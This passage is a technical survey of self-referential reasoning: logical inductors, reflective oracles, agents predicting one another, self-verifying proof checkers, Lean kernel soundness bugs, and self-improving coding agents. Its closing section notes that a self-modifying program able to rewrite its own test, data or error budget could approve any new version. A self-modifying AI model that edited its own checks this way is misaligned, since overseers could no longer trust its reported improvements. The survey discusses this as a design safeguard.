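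Let χₙ be equivalent to "on day n, the price of χₙ is below 80 cents". Suppose the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days. Each such χₙ would be true, so a trader could repeatedly buy shares for less than 79 cents and eventually collect $1 for each. If the price were above 81 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly sell shares that would turn out to be worthless. The trader can satisfy the continuity rule by placing smaller orders as the price nears 80 cents. The same argument works for any margin in place of 1 cent, so the prices approach 80 cents.

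Each χₙ is still either true or false, depending on whether its price ends up just below 80 cents. Over time, the proportion of true ones keeps returning to values near 80%, and no trader can find a profitable pattern in them. Once day n is over, a simple but possibly long calculation determines whether χₙ was true.

### Trust in later probabilities

A logical inductor's price for a sentence today is approximately the price it expects, on average, to give that sentence on a later day. If it assigns equal probability to a price of 90 cents and a price of 10 cents tomorrow, today's price should be about 50 cents. Like the other guarantees, this holds for any sequence of sentences that a program can generate quickly, with an error that approaches zero over time.

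A stronger theorem on self-trust says roughly that

the present probability of φ, given that its later probability will be above p, is at least p

Even if an inductor now considers φ unlikely, it would give φ a probability of at least about 0.95 on the assumption that it will later give φ more than 0.95. This resembles van Fraassen's principle of trusting one's own probabilities. The version of that principle about present probabilities contradicts the axioms of Cieśliński and colleagues.

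The rough version, read literally, is wrong for some sentences about their own future price. Let φ be equivalent to "the price of φ on a certain later day will be below 50 cents". If that price is 50 cents or more, φ is false, so the probability of φ given such a price should be 0.

The precise theorem avoids this by replacing the condition "above p" with a weight that is 0 for later prices up to p, then rises gradually to 1 slightly above p. The later price of φ will be so close to 50 cents that the weight for p = 0.5 is almost 0, so the theorem requires almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the inductor assigns φ a very low probability given a later probability of exactly 0.5, but a probability of about 0.5 given one extremely close to 0.5.

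Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of trust, because the inductor needs only a high probability that its later judgement is right.

### The cost of computability

These guarantees hold only in the long run. Changing a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could replace its probabilities for the first 10^100 days with random numbers, and every theorem above would still hold. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about what the program will believe on any particular day.

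The algorithm is also very slow because it searches for prices by trial and error, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". Some of this slowness is unavoidable. Suppose an inductor computed its prices in polynomial time. A trader could then calculate the price of χₙ in advance and determine whether χₙ was true. It could buy one share if χₙ was true or sell one if it was false, then wait for the list of theorems to confirm the result before trading again. Its orders wouldn't react to the market, so they would satisfy the continuity rule, and its profits would grow without limit. So no logical inductor computes all its prices in polynomial time. A quicker inductor is possible if only faster, simpler traders are allowed, but it learns fewer patterns.

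No computable method can both have coherent limits and become certain of every true claim of the form "this never happens". If a program never halts but PA can't prove it, the inductor's probability that the program halts stays above 0, even in the limit. This matters less in practice, because for any computable f, the inductor's probability that the program halts within f(n) steps goes to 0 as n grows.

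A logical inductor also can't identify which sentences affect a particular decision, such as a program's choice between two rewrites, so it can't concentrate its computing time on them.

Recent work mostly uses the trading criterion rather than the algorithm. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests logical induction for programs like FairBot, which may need to estimate whether the opponent will cooperate before they can prove it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related test to language models. It looks for limited Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens, and uses them as a training objective.

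Another line of work keeps exact fixed points but gives up ordinary computation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

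## Programs that ask an oracle about their own output

A logical inductor learns about its own probabilities over many days. Suppose instead that a randomised program could ask how likely it is to output 1 and get an answer at once. No ordinary program can answer this question correctly for every program, so the answers have to come from an oracle, an idealised subroutine that need not be computable. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, determines whether ordinary programs halt. It can't do the same for programs that consult it, because such a program could do the opposite of whatever the oracle answered.

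Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that covers these programs too. It manages this by sometimes answering at random.

### The contrary program

Let M be a program that may toss coins and consult an oracle O, and suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1. A query (M, p) asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability above p, where p is a fraction from 0 to 1. The oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions for every such query:

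- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0
- if M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, O may give either answer, or choose at random with any fixed probability

O's random answers to separate calls are independent, even for the same query. The definition is circular because M's probabilities depend on O's answers.

The contrary program M can read its own code. It sends the oracle O the query (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If O always answered 1, M would always output 0. Its probability of outputting 1 would then be 0, which is below 1/2, so O should have answered 0. If O always answered 0, M would always output 1, so O should have answered 1.

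Let O answer 1 with probability q, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, then 1 − q is above 1/2 and q should be 1, which is a contradiction, and if q is above 1/2, it should be 0, which is also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2, in which case M outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third condition allows any answer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must toss a fair coin for this query.

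If the contrary program asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, O must answer 1 with probability 0.7, which makes M output 1 with probability 0.3. A compliant program asks about itself at 1/2 and outputs the answer it gets. For this program, O can always answer 0, always answer 1, or flip a fair coin. So there is more than one reflective oracle, and they give different answers about some programs.

O always answers 1 when asked about the original contrary program at 0.49, and always answers 0 at 0.51. Repeated queries can narrow down any program's probability to any desired precision, but they can't establish that it is exactly 1/2. The reflection principle for sentences has the same limitation.

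### Why a reflective oracle exists

Let e(M) be the probability that M outputs 1, and q(M, p) the probability that O answers 1 to the query (M, p). Fallenstein and colleagues follow M one step at a time, treating what remains of the computation after each step as a new program:

- if M takes an ordinary step and becomes N, then e(M) = e(N)
- if M tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then e(M) = r·e(N) + (1 − r)·e(N′)
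- if M consults O, the same formula applies, with q in place of r
- if M halts, e(M) is 1 or 0, depending on the output

In the other direction, q(M, p) must be 1 if e(M) > p and 0 if e(M) < p, and it can be any value from 0 to 1 if e(M) = p.

For any values of e and q, these rules determine a set of permitted new values. A reflective oracle corresponds to values that belong to their own permitted set, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such values exist. The permitted sets are convex because wherever the rules don't fix a value, they allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. The closed-graph condition holds because the inequalities are strict, as in the proof for sentences. For the contrary program, the rules reduce to e = 1 − q and the condition on q, and the only solution is e = q = 1/2.

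This proof doesn't show how to find the values. For a finite set of queries there is a constructive alternative, provided the programs ask only about queries in the set and there is a fixed limit on how many calls they make. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the queries into a game whose Nash equilibria give correct answers. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.)

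For the contrary program, the game has three players. The main player chooses O's answer, and a copy player chooses the answer that M receives. The main player earns 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it earns 1 if the copy player chose 0, so that M outputs 1, and nothing otherwise. The third player earns 1 if it makes the same choice as the main player and the copy player makes the other choice. The copy player earns 1 for matching the third player. In equilibrium, these last two payoffs force the copy player to choose 1 exactly as often as the main player does, and the main player's payoffs then force both to choose 1 half the time.

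### Programs that may never halt

Suppose a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The original second condition requires O to answer 0 for every p above 0.3. The revised definition requires O to answer 0 only if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, which here means p above 0.5. O must still answer 1 for p below 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.5, O has some freedom in how it answers.

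Leike and colleagues let O answer 1 with any probability to each query in this range. In a stricter version, O must use a single cut-off in the range, say 0.42, and answer 1 below it and 0 above it. O then answers as if the program always halted and output 1 with probability 0.42. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Cole Wyeth and colleagues, extends the stricter version to programs with more than two possible outputs, where the probabilities O assigns to the outputs must add up to 1.

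This freedom limits what one can learn from the oracle. To find out whether a program halts, one might modify it to output 1 when it halts, then ask O about the modified program at probability 1/2. O must answer 1 if the program halts, but may answer anything, including 1, if it doesn't.

### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any required precision. If one could, we could write a new contrary program that computes the probability that O answers 1 when queried about that program at 1/2. This program tosses no coins and never calls O, so it always gives the same output, and O's answer must have probability 0 or 1. Computing the probability to within 1/3 is enough to tell which, and the program can then output the opposite, which contradicts O's answer. The original contrary program can't do this because a call to O returns only one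 random answer, not its probability.

However, Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate some reflective oracle in the limit. At stage k, it assigns probabilities to the first k queries on a list of all queries, using only multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests these probabilities by running the programs in those queries for at most k steps and checking whether their outputs contradict them. If they don't, it looks for a compatible assignment for stage k + 1 that passes the next test. If there is none, it goes back and tries another assignment.

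Since a reflective oracle exists, its rounded probabilities pass every test, so the search can always continue. Each stage has finitely many options, and the program abandons each one at most once, so its answer to any query converges. But the program can never determine whether its current answer is close to the final one. The search is also enormous, with about 10³⁰ possible assignments at stage 10 alone.

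No program that uses an oracle of this kind can decide halting. If one could, it could determine when the approximations had settled to within 1/3 by checking whether a search for a later change larger than 1/3 would halt. It could then compute O's answer about itself and do the opposite, which is the same contradiction as before.

Leike and colleagues conclude that no single method decides halting with every reflective oracle. Particular reflective oracles can still encode which programs halt. Wyeth and colleagues show that O's answers about a program that never halts can encode any probability distribution over infinite sequences, including the one that assigns probability 1 to the sequence recording which programs halt. A reflective oracle that encodes this distribution can't be approximated in the limit.

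### Players who predict one another

An agent that simulates a world containing similar agents may never finish, because each simulated agent starts simulating the others. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this by making a single query. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities, between 0 and 1, of two possible actions, and let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

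The agent asks O whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the action matching O's answer. If action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. This is below 1/2, so O answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the actions are equally good, O may answer at random.

The first theorem applies when the utilities are fractions and the program describing the world halts with probability 1. In that case, the agent takes a best action exactly when O answers its query correctly. The second theorem covers several such agents in one world. Their strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when O answers all their queries correctly.

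In matching pennies, player 1 wins if two coins show the same side, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 in effect asks whether player 2 is more likely to choose heads or tails, and makes the same choice. Player 2 asks the same about player 1 and makes the opposite choice. Together they behave like the contrary program, so both must choose heads with probability 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents of this design defect because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, whereas two copies of FairBot cooperate.

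These agents know each other's code, but a player who doesn't know the others' strategies can still learn to predict them if its initial beliefs give those strategies positive probability, a "grain of truth". Such beliefs are hard to construct. Leike and colleagues describe players of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who believe that the opponent will cooperate until some unknown step, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is always a strategy of the same kind, so two such players can learn to predict each other. But if they also think the opponent might copy their previous move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

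With a reflective oracle, the players can consider every strategy that a program with access to O can carry out. Such a program can also compute the best reply to a belief about all these strategies, using O to break ties, so the best reply is itself one of the strategies. Wyeth and colleagues derive three main results, which assume that the players value future rewards less and less, with weights that have a finite sum:

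| What the players know | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | A program can simulate the game | There are strategies, computable with O, that are best replies to each other in every situation, even those that never arise |
| The game only | The same computable game repeats forever; everyone sees all actions; everyone plays a best reply to beliefs that include all the strategies | With probability 1, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium and stays there |
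| Neither | A program with access to O can simulate the game; everyone uses Thompson sampling, with initial probabilities that programs with O can estimate | The probability that each strategy is an approximate best reply approaches 1 |

In Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The randomness makes the player explore, and without it, learning can fail in an unknown game. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always chooses heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always choosing heads. But if both players start out almost certain that any deviation will end their rewards forever, neither will ever deviate.

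All these results assume that the players share an oracle. In a game where two players win by making the same choice, one reflective oracle may select heads and another tails, so players with different oracles would confidently make opposite choices. Wyeth and colleagues admit that the assumption is hard to justify for separate players. They find it more reasonable for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

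### Agents that predict themselves as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses are about the whole universe, including the agent. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe, and its actions can be evidence about others. An agent confident that it is playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself expects the copy to cooperate if it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

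For these agents, a grain of truth means that their hypotheses include universes with agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle makes this possible, as long as a program with access to the oracle can simulate the environment. They also prove that several such agents eventually reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability. This equilibrium is weaker than a Nash equilibrium because each agent's strategy only has to be nearly optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to those of others.

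The proof assumes that the agents can plan over an unlimited future. The result can fail for agents that look only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. For some choices of the programming language that determines which hypotheses count as simple, there is a computable environment in which such an agent never settles on a best reply to its beliefs. The same is true of Self-AIXI, an earlier design that looks one step ahead. Its creators had conjectured that it would avoid this problem in all but exotic cases.

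Meulemans and colleagues object that a reflective oracle assigns arbitrary probabilities to programs that never halt, and that these probabilities can influence an agent's predictions. Their alternative oracle answers queries about a single predictor, such as "after this history, is the probability that the next bit is 1 above p?" The predictor is a weighted mixture of programs that can consult the same oracle, and a program that never halts contributes nothing. They prove that such an oracle exists for any initial weights that a program can approximate from below.

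The alternative has drawbacks too. All agents must start with the same weights, and a program has to fix a limit on its number of calls before writing each bit. The agents therefore can't plan perfectly, but they still reach an approximate equilibrium of the same general kind if their planning horizons grow without bound and their errors shrink to zero.

### Learning part of a pattern

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits by mixing computable hypotheses, with more weight on those that have short programs. No program can compute its predictions, so the predictor isn't one of its own hypotheses. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a version whose hypotheses are all the distributions that programs with access to a fixed oracle O can compute, including the predictor itself.

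Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, and an adversary chooses the other bits. The ordinary predictor can fail to learn this rule. Kusum cites a 2011 construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which the adversary uses the predictor's own forecasts, and the predictor keeps giving some of the repeated bits a probability well below 1. (They also proved that a rescaled version of the predictor learns all computable rules of this kind.)

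With a reflective oracle, the predictor learns the rule. The proof compares it with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever the rule applies and copies the predictor's forecasts elsewhere. Programs with access to O can compute those forecasts, so the mixture includes this hypothesis, and the mixture can't predict much worse than any of its members.

The general theorem covers any rule that gives computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. Let dₜ be the distance between the predictor's forecast at step t and the permitted range. If the true process obeys the bounds, then on average

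2·(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ (K + C)·ln 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The true process need not be computable. If K + C is 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence.

The forecasts are also calibrated on every sequence. For example, among the steps where the predicted probability of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.7, the weighted proportion of 1s converges to that range, provided the steps' total weight grows without limit. Steps near the ends of the range get less weight. Logical inductors have similar properties, but in general their average error is guaranteed only to keep returning close to zero. Kusum's predictor has a stronger guarantee because it sees each bit before predicting the next.

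Kusum also asks whether the predictor's forecasts contain enough information to compute all its hypotheses, and constructs a predictor for which they do. The new predictor stores the hypotheses' forecasts in the forecasts it makes after special histories, which consist of some number of 1s followed by a 0. To store a probability p, it forecasts a 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3, so a forecast of 8/15 encodes 3·8/15 − 1 = 0.6. Any sequence passes through at most one special history, so the change affects at most one of the forecasts for that sequence, and the new predictor gives every finite string at least a third of its original probability. It is an open question whether the original predictor's forecasts already contain all this information.

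## Self-description in working software

Ordinary software can contain a formal description of itself, and most examples are proof checkers. No computer can run a program that needs a reflective oracle. Nobody has finished building a Gödel machine, and the self-modifying programs named after it use tests or statistics instead of proofs.

### What a checker can prove about itself

A proof checker is correct if it accepts only proofs that follow the rules. Anyone who relies on the checker also needs its theory to be sound.

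A proof checker's correctness is a claim about a program and the strings it reads, so even Peano arithmetic can express it. A checker can apply the rules of an inconsistent theory correctly, so its correctness doesn't imply that the theory is consistent. The theory's soundness does imply this, so a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own soundness. A checker can therefore verify its own code, but proving its theory sound requires a further assumption.

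Metamath Zero, a very small checker by Mario Carneiro, aims for correctness down to the level of the processor. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) describes the instructions of x86-64 processors, the kind in most PCs, and enough of Linux for simple input and output. This description has the same role as Schmidhuber's hardware axioms. Its logic is equivalent to PA, which is enough because the theorems are about what a file of instructions does when it runs.

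Metamath Zero was meant to provide a proof checker that could verify its own binary, the file that the processor executes. According to the announcement of a keynote by Carneiro (2026), it can verify the machine code of a proof checker for itself. Users still have to assume that real processors and Linux match their formal descriptions, and that the axioms they give the checker are sound. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) cites a time of under 200 milliseconds for the checker to verify a whole library of ZFC proofs.

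### Higher-order logic inside itself

Higher-order logic (HOL) has variables for functions and sets as well as for individual objects. John Harrison's HOL Light, which checks proofs in this logic, has a core of only about 400 lines. In 2006 Harrison described a simplified version of that core in HOL and proved two results that come close to self-verification. He proved in HOL that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent and, with an extra axiom for a larger universe of sets, that full HOL is consistent.

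Ramana Kumar and colleagues later covered the rules for introducing definitions and verified a checker in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Their soundness proof assumes a set theory strong enough to contain a model of HOL.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar obtained a reflection principle by assuming a large-cardinal axiom, which states that a certain very large infinite set exists. For a given φ, their software uses this assumption to produce a proof of "if HOL proves φ, then φ". This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because HOL can't prove the assumption. HOL has no truth predicate for its whole language, so the software has to write a separate proof for each φ. Fallenstein and Kumar used an infinite series of such assumptions to extend the method to programs that replace themselves.

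Candle (2022), a verified version of HOL Light, extends the guarantee to machine code. Its designers used HOL4, another checker for the same logic, to prove that every theorem the running program outputs is valid in HOL.

### Rocq and Lean

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use type theory, in which a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A small central part of the software, called the kernel, checks a proof by working out the type of the expression. This often requires simplifying two expressions to see whether they are equal.

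MetaRocq is a type checker for Rocq, written and verified in Rocq. Carneiro points out in *Lean4Lean* that MetaRocq's soundness proof depends on simplification always terminating. Proving termination would also prove Rocq's theory consistent, so MetaRocq has to assume it terminates. MetaRocq also assumes that Rocq's test for acceptable recursive definitions is correct, though that test has had soundness bugs. It can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features that the library uses.

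In Lean the same assumption would be false, since Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel found an expression that Lean can go on simplifying forever. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker for Lean in Lean, therefore stops and reports an error after 1,000 nested calls of its main functions. This limit does not affect correctness, which concerns only the proofs a checker accepts, and it is high enough for all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

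Lean4Lean checks Mathlib and everything it depends on in about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official C++ kernel. It can also check its own source code. The first version of the paper, Carneiro (2024), reported only initial steps towards verifying the checker. Since then Carneiro has proved that its four main functions do what they should, apart from a few features, as long as the list of earlier definitions and theorems stays fixed. The proof does not yet cover adding to that list, which a working kernel does constantly. It also leaves out inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members, as 0 and S build the natural numbers.

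The proof also rests on some unproved conjectures. One is that any two types of the same expression are equal in Lean's sense. Carneiro published a proof of this conjecture in 2019 but later found an error. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) reports that work on a proof for the whole theory is still under way.

The table compares four of these systems.

| System | Logic of the description | Lowest level it covers | Main assumptions |
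|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath Zero | Equivalent to PA | Processor instructions | The processor and Linux match their description; the user's axioms are sound |
| Candle | HOL | Machine code | A set theory that contains a model of HOL; the processor matches its description |
| MetaRocq | Rocq's type theory | Source code | Simplification always ends; the test for recursive definitions is right |
| Lean4Lean | Lean's type theory | Source code | Several conjectures about types; inductive types and new definitions work as intended |

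### How far to trust Lean's theorems

Even a perfect kernel would be only as reliable as Lean's theory. Carneiro showed in 2019 that this theory is consistent if a certain extension of ZFC is. For each number n, the extension has an axiom stating that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. (An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it satisfy all of ZFC's axioms.)

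Consistency alone is a weak reason to trust Lean, since the self-hating theory is also consistent if PA is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves the more useful result that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same sentences about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. So if Lean proves that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2), anyone who accepts the set theory should accept that too. The same holds for theorems that a program halts or never halts.

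The result depends on translating "number" in the usual way. Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent" is true. That model has extra numbers, one of which counts there as the code of a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, Lean's own natural numbers include no such code.

Bresolin and Mamino's theorem also shows that, for each n, Lean proves the consistency of set theory with n inaccessible cardinals, because set theory with n + 1 of them proves it. If Lean is consistent, it can't prove this for every n in a single theorem, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The same limit applies to PA and its finite fragments.

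### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Verification has already exposed a serious mistake in the official kernel. Carneiro was trying to prove that a function correctly detects whether an expression contains certain variables. The function read a number from a 64-bit field stored alongside the expression instead of examining the expression itself, and only 20 bits of the field were available for that number. If the number was too large, Lean printed an error message and carried on with 0, which meant "no variables". Using a variant of this bug, Carneiro hid a variable inside 2^24 (about 17 million) nested operations and derived that two different levels of types were equal, which was enough to make the kernel unsound.

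Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash instead. This is safe in practice, but it leaves a gap in the verification, which assumes that the stored number is always correct. The stored number is always below 2^20 by Lean's own definitions, while the correct number can be any size. The assumption is therefore false, and someone could in principle use it to prove anything.

Two more bugs became known in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). That bug allowed a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel to get any statement accepted as a theorem.

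The other bug let Lean accept an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar published on 25 July. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd n with 3n + 1 always leads to 1. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), the kernel had failed to check part of the definition of some inductive types.

The developers had a fix ready an hour after the formal report, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian excerpted on the forum Tildes. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof, but because of an unrelated bug. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's treatment of inductive types and had not yet verified that part.

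A program that acted on whatever Lean accepted would have been as vulnerable to error as a Gödel machine with a flipped bit in memory. Checking proofs with a second kernel helps, because a false proof then has to exploit a different bug in each kernel, but the Collatz proof did exploit bugs in both.

### The unfinished Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink, working in Schmidhuber's group, built a programming system called Sleight as a platform for a Gödel machine. In a 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, he described what such a system must make available to the programs it runs.

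Sleight translates programs from the language Scheme into its own code and runs them on an interpreter. A running program can read and change the interpreter's registers. These include the values of all variables and the call stack, which records the procedures in progress and where each should resume. Since all code is the value of some variable, a program can also access its complete text.

Access to the state is of limited use unless a program can choose when to look at it. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave about 50 million opportunities per second on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. By default, the inspected process stops until the inspection is over, so its memory does not change while a program reads it. A program can also let the process resume at once and watch it change, even if that process is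 the program itself.

An interpreter is also a program, so one might want access to the interpreter that runs it, then to the next one, and so on. Earlier systems imitated this infinite "reflective tower" by nesting interpreters. Steunebrink objected that if there were always more hidden state to expose, the rules for what the machine does would be circular or have no foundation. Sleight has a single interpreter and keeps a stack of saved interpreter states. It moves up a level by taking a state off the stack and resuming it, and moves down by putting the current state on the stack. One finite set of rules therefore describes the whole machine, which is what a Gödel machine needs for its hardware axioms.

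Steunebrink considered the problem of access solved. The next task was to write the interpreter's rules inside a program that the interpreter runs, so that a theorem prover could reason about them. The prover would then have to reason about code that was running, had limited time, and included the prover itself. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Steunebrink was also working on a different approach, in which people would teach and test a growing system much as they raise a child. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical Gödel machine remained out of reach until agents based on language models arrived. Those agents don't prove that their changes are improvements.

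### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model stays fixed and the agent rewrites the code around it. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring that can edit code.
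2. The parent analyses the records of its attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and agents that do well enough on more.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects. The original agent solved 20%. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have missed it. A Gödel machine can also accept a temporary loss, but only with a proof that later gains will make up for it.

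The improvements still helped when Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of 200 tasks and the improved one 59.5%. However, choosing the best of many agents by their scores tends to favour lucky ones. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used during the search but only 30.7% of the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier than the rest.

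The Darwin Gödel Machine does not guarantee that any particular change is an improvement, even on average. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at improving itself. The agents cannot change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher.

Other systems relax some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can edit the procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley–Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of its descendants. This measure is closer to Schmidhuber's utility, which includes the effects of all later rewrites, but it is still estimated from benchmark results.

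### A statistical certificate

A program that tries enough useless changes will eventually find one that looks good by chance. If a test accepts 5% of useless changes, a program that independently tests 40 of them has about an 87% chance of accepting at least one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability of ever accepting a useless change.

The program starts with a total error budget, say 5%, and reserves part of it before each test. For test number k it can reserve

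0.05 / (k·(k+1))

which is 2.5% for the first test, about 0.83% for the second and about 0.42% for the third. However many tests there are, these amounts add up to at most 5%. The program fixes the candidate and the rules of the test, collects new data, and adopts the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved amount. If each test is valid, the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

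Wu and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with 100 categories. In each round the program trained three copies of the classifier further, at different learning rates, and chose the most promising. It then compared this candidate with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images:

| Round | Only the candidate was right | Only the current version was right | Decision |
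|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,941 | 954 | Adopt |
| 2 | 401 | 405 | Reject |

The second candidate had looked 0.43 percentage points better on the data the program used to choose it, but the new draws didn't confirm this.

In another experiment, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method for calculating areas under curves in 2,000 simulated runs. When it adopted any change that looked good in a quick test, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With certificates, none did, and the program solved slightly more problems (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but it needed about nine times as much data. A simpler rule that allowed each test a 5% error rate did just as well with less data. In other simulations, the shared error budget prevented more errors than the simpler rule, but nearly all of the additional errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and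 the program missed more real improvements.

A 2026 revision of the paper no longer counts several earlier results as certified, including those on a simulated lunar lander, because the published error bounds didn't support them.

The certificate is much weaker than a target theorem. It compares two versions on one fixed measure and doesn't show whether continuing the search would be better than switching. It also depends on the new data being a fair sample of whatever the measure is supposed to cover. The program must not be able to rewrite the test, its data or the record of the error budget, since it could then approve any new version.

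Small improvements also become harder to certify as the program uses up its budget. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for one standard test, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of certifying a one-point improvement at the first attempt, and about 503,000 are enough at the hundredth. If the evidence from any one test has a fixed limit on its strength, the expected number of changes the program adopts is finite, even if it runs forever. Like the agent that starts with T₇, it eventually stops rewriting itself, unless it can keep gathering stronger evidence.
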